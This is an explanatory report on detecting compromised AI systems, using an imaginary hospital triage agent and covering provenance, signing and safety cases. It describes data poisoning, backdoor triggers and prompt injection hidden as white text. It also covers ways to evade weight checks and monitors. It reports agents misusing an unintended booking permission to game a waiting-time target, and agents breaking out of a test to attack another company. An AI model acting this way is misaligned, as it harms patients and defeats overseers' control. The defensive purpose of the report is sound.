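# Detecting and responding to compromised AI systems: audit records, human oversight and incident procedures

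## What counts as a compromised AI system

A compromised AI system is one that somebody has altered or taken control of without authorization. The intruder may have changed the training data, the model itself, the instructions it runs under or the software around it. An intruder can also take control without changing any files, because many AI systems will follow instructions that appear in the text they read. Much of what security teams have learned from decades of break-ins to ordinary software still applies, but reading the program to see what it does works poorly for AI models. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which no engineer can check line by line, and a tampered model may answer correctly on almost every input anyone tries.

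Official guidance on such cases is new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal guide to handling computer-security incidents, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. In its workshop report, covered in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warned that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use for the technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

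### The parts that someone can alter

An imaginary hospital receives several hundred referral letters a day from family doctors. Its engineers downloaded a language model with open weights, which the maker publishes for others to use. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the hospital's past letters and the urgency that consultants had given each one. The resulting assistant reads each new letter, looks up the clinic's rules in a document store, sets an urgency and books the appointment. Engineers would call it an agent because it acts through other software without a person approving each step.

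A model's pipeline is the chain of data, code, machines and people that produces it and keeps it in service, starting with the training data. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in that data. After such an attack, the hospital would see its assistant underrate one kind of patient while overall accuracy hardly changed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the commercial example of fake reviews that bias a model towards certain products. The hospital's model was also trained on the original maker's data, which the hospital has never seen.

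The training code, the scripts that clean the letters and adjust the weights, can introduce the same fault into a model even when the data are clean. The model then behaves differently from the one the approved scripts produce from the same letters. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals and restore if something goes wrong. A doctored checkpoint has no visible effect until someone restores it, when the assistant starts making mistakes that the previous version did not make. The weights in service may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. The assistant would pass its routine tests but move letters containing a certain odd phrase ahead of others in the queue.

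Other parts are used only when the model is running. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives with every letter. If someone edits it, the model's behaviour changes abruptly for all letters, though the weights stay the same. A false page in the document store causes errors only in cases that use it, and the assistant may cite the page correctly while making them.

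The assistant's tools are the functions it can call, such as the booking system, and its credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to them. Misuse of either shows up as bookings that don't correspond to any letter. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026), he warns that AI systems create accounts and keys that never appear in the inventories responders work from, so after a theft nobody can tell what the thief could access. The last component is the serving software, which loads the weights and passes text in and out. If someone has altered it, the same weights give different answers on a clean machine, or copies of letters go to an unfamiliar address.

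An attacker can also compromise an assistant without changing any of these parts. A referral letter might contain an instruction to mark the patient as urgent, written in white type on a white background. This is prompt injection, and it works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, a weakness described in a Center for Internet Security report that Help Net Security covered in *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). If the assistant files the letter in its document store, the instruction stays there and can affect later sessions.

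The Coalition for Secure AI counts model theft as a security incident, and the hospital would want to know about it, but copying the weights alone does not change how the assistant works. Patients could still be at risk, because someone with enough access to copy the weights may also have been able to change them.

### Hashes and signatures

Ordinary cryptography can reliably detect whether a file has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file, whether a one-page letter or a hundred gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and altering a single weight changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint, and trying files at random would take about 2^256 attempts.

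But an intruder who can replace the model file can often replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature helps because it is calculated from the file's hash using a private key, a secret number held by the model's maker. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If the check succeeds, the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed. In 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and foreign partners recommended digital signatures for the data behind AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

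Neither tool shows whether the file was sound to begin with. If someone poisoned the letters before training, the hospital will hash and sign a poisoned model, and every later check will succeed. The hospital also has no approved version of tomorrow's post to compare it with. A letter with hidden instructions could arrive with a valid signature from a surgery whose computer an attacker controls.

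### One symptom, three causes

Suppose a nurse notices that the clinic's AI assistant has given a patient with a suspected tumour a routine appointment four months away. Somebody may have tampered with the system, such as an outsider who planted a letter or an employee who edited the urgency rules. The cause may instead be a malfunction. For example, family doctors may have adopted a new letter template in the spring, and the assistant overlooks the box where they now write "suspected cancer". Engineers call this drift, a decline in accuracy as the inputs move away from the training data, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists it separately from poisoning and other attacks on the pipeline. It is also possible that no attacker was involved and that the assistant, instructed to keep the clinic within its waiting-time target, moved urgent patients to a list the target does not cover, using a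 booking permission that nobody meant it to use.

US agencies now have a term for incidents like the waiting-list case. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor therefore count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Another footnote distinguishes a control incident, where the AI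 system is the source of the trouble, from the older term "cybersecurity incident", where a system or its information is the target.

This classification is more detailed than the one NIST staff proposed in the spring. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) offered two categories: attacks on the AI, and harm the AI causes through misuse or malfunction. It put prompt injection in the first category. The second included both made-up answers and "reward hacking", in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. The waiting-list manoeuvre would also have fallen into the second category, along with the overlooked box on the template. Since October, the manoeuvre has had its own definition.

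In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of hijacked and backdoored agents a blind spot. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the matter, and the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers those cases, which weakens the complaint. The practical problem is that the October definition sorts incidents by cause, which the hospital does not know on the first day.

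It may not know for some time. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for the investment firm In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) says that understanding what went wrong can take up to weeks and that every system should have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. Running the letter through the assistant again may not settle the matter, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. Ordinary network monitoring may also have missed a prompt injection. Participants in the NIST workshop raised both difficulties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Asking the assistant for its reasons does not settle the matter either. The TechRadar piece rightly advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and checking it against logs the agent cannot write to.

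Responders still have to identify the cause, because the remedies differ and the wrong one can make things worse. Restoring last month's weights fixes tampered weights, provided that copy is clean. It does not remove a planted letter from the document store, or stop an agent with untampered weights from finding the same unguarded permission again. Retraining on recent letters is a sensible remedy for drift, but it will do harm if those letters are poisoned. After an attack, unlike a malfunction, responders also need to find out which other systems the stolen credentials opened and what else the intruder left behind.

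The categories can also overlap. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers with no one directing it, this is a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the owner of the computers. To the owner, it looks like any other intrusion. An attacker may also plant an instruction to do something small, and the agent may go much further than the attacker wanted. The footnote's phrase "primary cause" allows for such mixed cases but gives no rule for classifying them.

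### How often there is an attacker

For a long time, most AI incidents probably involved no attacker. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker, leaving about eight attacks in more than thirty years. Nearly all of those systems predate language-model agents that read incoming email and act on it, so the figure is best treated as historical.

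Newer counts look quite different, but the largest one covers AI incidents of all kinds, not just compromised systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label these incidents and tags about half as intentionally caused, a share that MIT found rose every year from 2021 to 2025. However, most of the malicious cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake video. Using a working video generator for fraud does not compromise the generator. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes incidents in which AI is the victim from those in which it helps the attacker deceive people or work faster.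 Only the first kind involves a compromised system. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the only check of the language model's labels so far, a pilot with two human reviewers and ten incidents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hospital's situation because it covers only agents. It contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 are safety failures with no adversary, and 285 are vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers or vendors disclosed, nearly always before anyone was harmed. Of the 184 records in which a real party suffered a consequence, 92 are from the attack group and 87 are safety failures.

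Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of this as a rate, since the registry has no figure for how many agents are running and its contents depend on who publishes. They also declare a conflict of interest, as their employer sells agent-security products. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases hold only what someone reported or volunteered. This gap is worse than usual for compromise, because a backdoor that nobody has found appears in no database, and a poisoning that the hospital attributed to drift would be recorded as a malfunction. The In-Q-Tel figure might once have excused the hospital for assuming a malfunction when the nurse raised the alarm, but with the registry available, it would have no good reason to assume either a malfunction or an attack.

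### From record to response

Handling a suspected compromise follows a fixed order: records, detection, human judgement, response. Records come first because, as Saul writes of such evidence, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The records he says customers most often lack include logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the history of model versions, and traces of each step an agent took.

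Detection compares the system's behavior with what people expect from the records and earlier tests. It can show that something is wrong but seldom why, so a person with the information, authority and time must judge the most likely cause and decide whether to stop the assistant while patients are waiting. Staff then contain the damage, investigate it, return the system to a state the hospital has reason to trust, and inform those who need to know.

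Each step depends on how well the one before it was done. If the hospital stored a hash of the weights on the day it put them into service, somewhere an intruder could not reach, an engineer can check within minutes whether the file has changed since. The hospital may never be able to rule out a hidden instruction if it did not keep the letters exactly as the assistant received them, including any white text.

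## What safety-critical software assurance asks for and what carries over to AI

Engineers who write flight software already keep many of the records that the hospital would need, because regulators won't certify an airliner without them. This practice, called software assurance, involves gathering evidence during development that the software does what it should and nothing else. It was developed to deal with accidental mistakes in code that people wrote line by line. Only part of it carries over to the assistant, because the assistant's weights come from training and an intruder's changes are deliberate.

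### How DO-178C works

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and regulators in the US and Europe accept it as a way to show that software is fit for civil aircraft. Analysts assess what would happen if a given aircraft function failed, and the worst outcome determines the level assigned to the software behind that function. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes a scale that runs from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

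The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. An objective is something specific they have to demonstrate, for instance that their tests cover every requirement. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, gives these counts:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
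| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it, according to Ansys, another tool vendor. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more that must be met with independence, so much of the extra effort on the most dangerous software goes into having someone else check the work.

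Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is below 800 feet with its wheels up. The developers link that requirement to the part of the design that handles it, the code that implements it and the tests that run that code. The software-quality reference arc42 notes that these links run in both directions. A reviewer can start from each requirement and confirm that the team built and tested it, or start from a line of code and look for the requirement that explains it. If there is none, the team must remove the line or account for it.

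This backward check can also expose sabotage. If a saboteur added a few lines that silenced the warning on one particular date, those lines would not trace back to any requirement, and a careful reviewer should find them. The check is the closest thing in software assurance to a general method for finding backdoors, although its inventors were mostly worried about leftover code and misunderstandings.

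Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision go both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The wheels warning needs three tests to meet level A. The alarm should sound at 700 feet with the wheels up, and stay silent at 900 feet with the wheels up and at 700 feet with the wheels down. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is probably missing, or the code should not be there.

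Configuration management links all this evidence to the version of the software it describes. The team freezes a named set of files, called a baseline, and changes it only through a recorded and reviewed request. Anyone who finds a fault writes a problem report stating the version affected, and the report stays open until somebody shows that the fix works. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* treats baselines and problem reports as parts of configuration management. Together they let an investigator rebuild the software that was flying on a given day.

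Developers' tools can introduce faults or hide them, so a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool by collecting evidence that it can be trusted. Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether anyone checks its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes the same approach to AI tools. It would not require qualification if people fully and independently verify a tool's output, but would require it where a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked.

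For software, the regulator accepts evidence of careful work in place of a measured failure rate, which none of the 71 objectives requires. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours, but that limit applies to the aircraft's systems.

### Failure-rate targets and attackers

Chemical plants, railways and makers of industrial machinery follow IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets for four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that runs continuously may fail dangerously once every 100,000 to one million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows one dangerous failure every 100 million to one billion hours. For a function that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, the chance that it fails when needed must be below one in ten at level 1 and below one in 10,000 at level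 4. Engineers can estimate such figures for a valve from how valves wear out. For software, the standard prescribes development techniques for each level, much as DO-178C does.

Calculations of this kind assume that failures are random and independent. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But an attacker who can switch off one pump over the network can probably switch off the other a second later.

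RTCA published DO-326A in 2014 for this reason. It adds a security process alongside the safety assessment and covers what it calls "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", including malware and forged data. Analysts list the ways into an aircraft's systems, such as a maintenance laptop or the passengers' network, and follow each path to the functions an intruder could reach. They judge how difficult the attack would be and how serious its effects would be, then add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have no table of attacks per flight hour to use, because attackers try harder when a new weakness appears.

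This carries over to the hospital with little change. Its staff can list everyone and everything able to write to the training letters, the checkpoints, the system prompt and the document store, then ask how each could harm a patient. The referral letters belong on the list too, since anyone can send one.

### What a learned model lacks

The triage assistant must respond to any letter that mentions suspected cancer by arranging an urgent appointment, but no line of code implements this requirement. The serving software does the same kind of arithmetic for a referral letter as for a recipe, and the medical behaviour comes from the weights. A reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, whether or not someone has tampered with it. The backward check that would have exposed the saboteur's lines therefore does not work on weights.

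Test coverage doesn't carry over well either. Processing a single letter runs nearly all of the code that computes an answer, so the hospital could report almost complete statement coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about the model. Researchers have tried counting how many of a network's internal units (neurons) become active during testing. But a set of tests can activate every neuron at some point without ever producing the combination that a backdoor's trigger produces.

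The aviation industry has accepted the problem since at least 2021, when SAE International's gap analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined how and why engineers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. EASA concedes that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, the step that makes tracing possible.

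The parts of DO-178C that deal with files and people carry over to AI much better. The hospital can freeze a baseline, require a second person to approve changes and keep each problem report open until someone has explained the problem. But the baseline has to be larger, covering the training data, cleaning scripts, training settings, system prompt and the clinic's rules as well as the weights, ideally with signed provenance for anything that came from outside.

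### Learning assurance, AMLAS and the car industry

EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers first define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as the operational design domain. For the hospital, these might be typed letters in English about adult patients. The developers then work out what data would represent those conditions, record where the data came from and who labelled it, and keep some of it out of training. After training, they measure how well the model performs on the held-out data and whether small, harmless changes to an input alter the answer. Engineers often compress a model before putting it into service, so the developers repeat the tests on the compressed version.

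Requirements now trace to data and measured performance instead of lines of code. After a suspected poisoning, responders can use these links to find out which surgery supplied the odd letters and which versions of the model were trained on them. The links would not reliably expose a backdoor, because a careful attacker would preserve good average performance on unseen letters.

EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper containing this guidance in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. EASA says the new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and explores systems that run with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA also published a separate proposal that would turn the general framework into detailed specifications. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply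 those specifications to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still describing this work as guidance and proposals, and it listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual conference, so a model like the hospital's is still some way from having an approved process for use in aircraft.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 and have since been writing the industry's own standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. By August 2025 the committee had published the gap analysis and a list of terms. Its slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target date for the standard.

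The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI components and sets requirements for data, training, testing and monitoring on the road. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that the organisation must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

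The hospital could start most easily with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which a team at the University of York released in 2021. It is free guidance with no legal force. In six stages, users define the scope, turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the model, manage the data, and train, verify and deploy the model. Each stage comes with a template for arguing that the evidence is good enough. At the data stage, for example, the hospital would have to argue that its past letters include enough rare cancers, and a reviewer could disagree.

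### What testing can prove

Let p be the chance that the assistant misjudges a randomly chosen letter. If the letters are independent, the chance that it handles n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run with no mistakes, the usual upper limit for p is the value that would give such a run only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 puts that limit very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 letters without a mistake, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

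The same rule shows why nobody tests an aircraft's software to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. It would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, works through a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

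They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the first bug fix and the sixth. On that trend it would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose among the versions' outputs by vote. This works if the versions fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate at such low failure rates. Littlewood likewise found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

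Ashmore (2014), by contrast, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The triage assistant is closer to that description than a flight computer is, and its target need not be one in a billion. The hospital could run 300,000 old letters through it over a few days, and if it made no errors, that would put the error rate below one in 100,000. However, the hospital could not count letters that the model had trained on, and a consultant would have to check each answer.

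This arithmetic assumes that the letters in service resemble the letters in the test, but an attacker can send one that doesn't. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears in one honest letter in a trillion. A test on a million honest letters would miss it 99.9999% of the time, and the hospital would correctly conclude that fewer than three honest letters in a million go wrong. An attacker could then make the assistant fail by sending a letter that contains the phrase. The bound still holds for honest letters but does not cover this one. Testing another million honest letters would not help, because p is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, and the attacker picks the input on purpose. Mathematicians can prove that some small networks behave properly on every permitted input, but they cannot do this for models with billions of weights.

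An intruder can also alter the model's weights after testing ends. A clean test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so the hospital should store a hash of those weights with the result.

### An assurance case for one claim

The hospital can make a stronger promise about detecting changes than about how the system behaves, because a hash comparison reveals any change to a file, whichever one an attacker chooses. To show that the promise holds, the hospital would write an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. A good assurance case also includes a description of what would prove it wrong.

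Take the claim "a change to the triage assistant's weights would be noticed within a day". The words need pinning down first. "Change" means any difference from the approved weights, and "noticed" means that a person on duty has opened the alarm. The day runs from the moment of the change. An imaginary but realistic case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
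|---|---|---|
| The stored hash matches the approved weights, and nobody who runs the assistant can alter it | Signed approval record; access list for the separate store | One administrator controls both systems |
| The checker reads the weights that the assistant is using | Design review; a trial in which an engineer swaps the file | An intruder changes only the copy in memory, or shows the checker a clean file |
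| The check runs every six hours, and a missed check raises the same alarm | Ninety days of run records | An intruder disables the checker and the alarm together |
| Someone opens the alarm within twelve hours | Twenty unannounced drills, all on time | The change comes on a public holiday, or false alarms have taught staff to ignore it |

A change might wait six hours for the next check, the check and its message might take another hour, and the person on duty has twelve hours to respond, for a total of nineteen hours.

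Two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. After twenty successful drills, the rule from the previous section still allows a failure rate of about one in seven, and an intruder can choose to attack on a bad day, such as Christmas Eve. The hospital would learn more from drills on the worst days of the year than from drills on random ones. The memory problem is more serious, because a file check cannot detect a change made only in memory. The hospital must either add a check on the running model or claim only that it would notice a change to the file.

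Even a perfect version would not cover the system prompt, the letters, or weights that were already bad when the hospital approved them. But the claim's narrowness is useful in an emergency. If responders learn that an intruder had the administrator's password, they can see at once which line has failed and stop relying on it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, are now trying something similar on a much larger scale. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the idea to make developers responsible for explaining why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases* that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they leave questions about method open.

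The most detailed company plan came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

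Several of the rules would look familiar to an aviation engineer. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report", in which someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and a newly found flaw that might invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every run it affects. These last two rules are the most useful for handling a compromise, because they link the safety case to a response when it fails.

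Critics of safety cases cite the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case was barely a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. The document served to justify a decision already made. A company racing to train its next AI model has at least as strong a motive to write a safety case that does the same.

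Some doubts come from within the assurance profession. Habli, who helped create AMLAS, is a co-author of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule. He wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human error (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

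By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting software applies here too, because layers multiply safety only if they fail independently, and a model or an intruder that has learned to deceive one monitor may well deceive another of the same kind.

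The dissent report is a form of independent verification. Aviation also lets a colleague in the same company do the verification, but the aircraft maker must then satisfy a regulator that can refuse to let the aircraft fly. OpenAI has brought in four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will test claims much like those in the hospital's table. These include claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and that the assessors lack the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

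Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify how anyone would enforce those limits or what role governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

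## Tracing a model back to its data, code and training run

The hospital's assurance case relied on one stored hash of the approved weights. The hash would reveal a later change to the file, but it doesn't show which letters the model was trained on or which version of the cleaning scripts ran. For that, the hospital needs a provenance record, a verifiable statement of which data, code and process produced the model. It can assemble one from several parts, each of which detects a different kind of substitution.

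### One signature for a whole set of files

The language model the hospital downloaded consists of many files. Several hold the weights, one holds the settings, and another holds the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works with. The hospital also keeps its training letters in batches called shards. The hospital starts by hashing every file and writing the hashes into a list called a manifest.

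If each file were signed separately, an intruder could combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both files would pass, although the maker never released them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that prevents this with a single signature over the whole manifest. The team, from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, developed the format through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. If someone changes anything in one shard, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and the hospital knows which shard to look at. If the intruder also edits the manifest, the signature check fails.

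Signing a model requires a private key, and a key that stays valid for years is worth stealing. Sigstore, an open-source set of signing tools, instead ties a short-lived key to an account the engineer already has and records the signature in a log, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. A thief who got into the engineer's account could still produce a valid signature for a doctored model, but the public log would then contain an entry the engineer never made. Google (2025) points out that anyone can audit the log, though someone at the hospital has to watch it for this to help. A hospital that doesn't want to publish its release dates can run a private copy of Sigstore.

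Anyone checking a model's signature must also specify who should have signed it. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. A script that accepted any valid signature would accept a tampered model that an attacker had signed under their own name.

### A record of each step

The hospital now has a signed manifest for its letters and another for its weights, but nothing connects the two. An intruder could leave the approved letters unchanged, train the model on a different set and let the engineer sign the result, and both manifests would still pass verification. To catch this, the hospital needs a signed statement from the training machine that lists its inputs and the weights it produced.

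in-toto, an open-source framework, provides a format for such statements. Each one identifies the files it concerns, gives the type of statement and then sets out the content. SLSA, a set of supply-chain rules from OpenSSF, uses this format for build provenance, which describes how and from what somebody built a file. The hospital would produce one statement when its scripts turn raw letters into clean shards, and another when training turns the shards and the downloaded model into new weights. A checker then confirms that the hashes leaving the first step are the ones entering the second. If an intruder swaps the shards in between, the hashes differ. If he changes the training script, its hash no longer matches the version that a second engineer approved.

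SLSA is meant to guard against attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, where intruders tampered with the company's software while it was being built. *SLSA for Models* is a trial project that applies SLSA's rules to machine learning. When researchers find a flaw in a training framework, they can also use the project's statements about how each model was built to identify which models were trained with the flawed version and may need retraining.

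However, an intruder who controls the training machine can make it sign a false statement. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, tried to reduce this risk by training models on a platform that developers don't control. Developers upload their data, starting model and settings, and the platform runs a fixed training routine and signs the record itself. Developers cannot run their own code there because it might falsify the record.

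Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and a larger dataset would take longer to hash, but the added time should remain small compared with training time. The limits on what users can train are a bigger drawback. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so the hospital could not use it to fine-tune its language model. The platform also signs everything with a single key, and anyone who stole that key could forge a complete history.

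### The list of components

A bill of materials lists what a system contains. The hospital's would include the downloaded model, the letter shards, the training framework and the serving software, each with its version. If the model's maker withdraws a release, the hospital can search the list to find every system that depends on that release. If the list includes the model's hash, the hospital can also detect when a supplier replaces the model but keeps the old name.

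Two widely used bill-of-materials formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 have fields for AI, though Vandendriessche and colleagues report that adoption remains limited. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that the current standards do not capture the full complexity of AI systems. Even a complete list leaves out the history of each change. For example, *Agentic process evidence* notes that a bill of materials would not show which model and tools produced an AI-assisted edit or whether a person reviewed it. The hospital would have to keep this information in its build records.

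In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of entries for an AI bill of materials. The entries include hashes of the model and its datasets, the earlier models it was built from, and where the data came from and how people collected and labelled it. The list is voluntary. Authors who follow it but cannot access the model file must enter the file's hash as unknown, so a bill could meet the guidelines and still be useless for checking the weights.

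### Checks before each use

Google recommends verifying a model's signature whenever someone uploads it to a public hub, chooses it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for further training. The hospital would therefore check the downloaded model before fine-tuning it and the finished assistant before installing it.

The hospital should check the weights again every time the serving software loads them, because an intruder may have replaced the file on the server since installation. The software should hash the same bytes it puts into memory. If a separate program checked the file beforehand, an intruder could swap the file between the check and the load.

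A valid signature shows only that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, so letters that an attacker poisoned before the hospital signed them would pass all of these checks. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would get past their platform. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training machines.

### Proving how a model was trained

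The hospital can inspect its own letters but not the data used to train the model it downloaded. The maker could sign a statement listing the data and code, but a dishonest maker, or an insider who added a few documents, could sign a false one. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the maker.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The model's maker saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. An auditor repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud later proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the maker hands over the data, code and checkpoints for statistical tests. A model usually does better than expected on examples it has just seen, so one test checks whether each checkpoint does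 unusually well on the data that reportedly came right before it.

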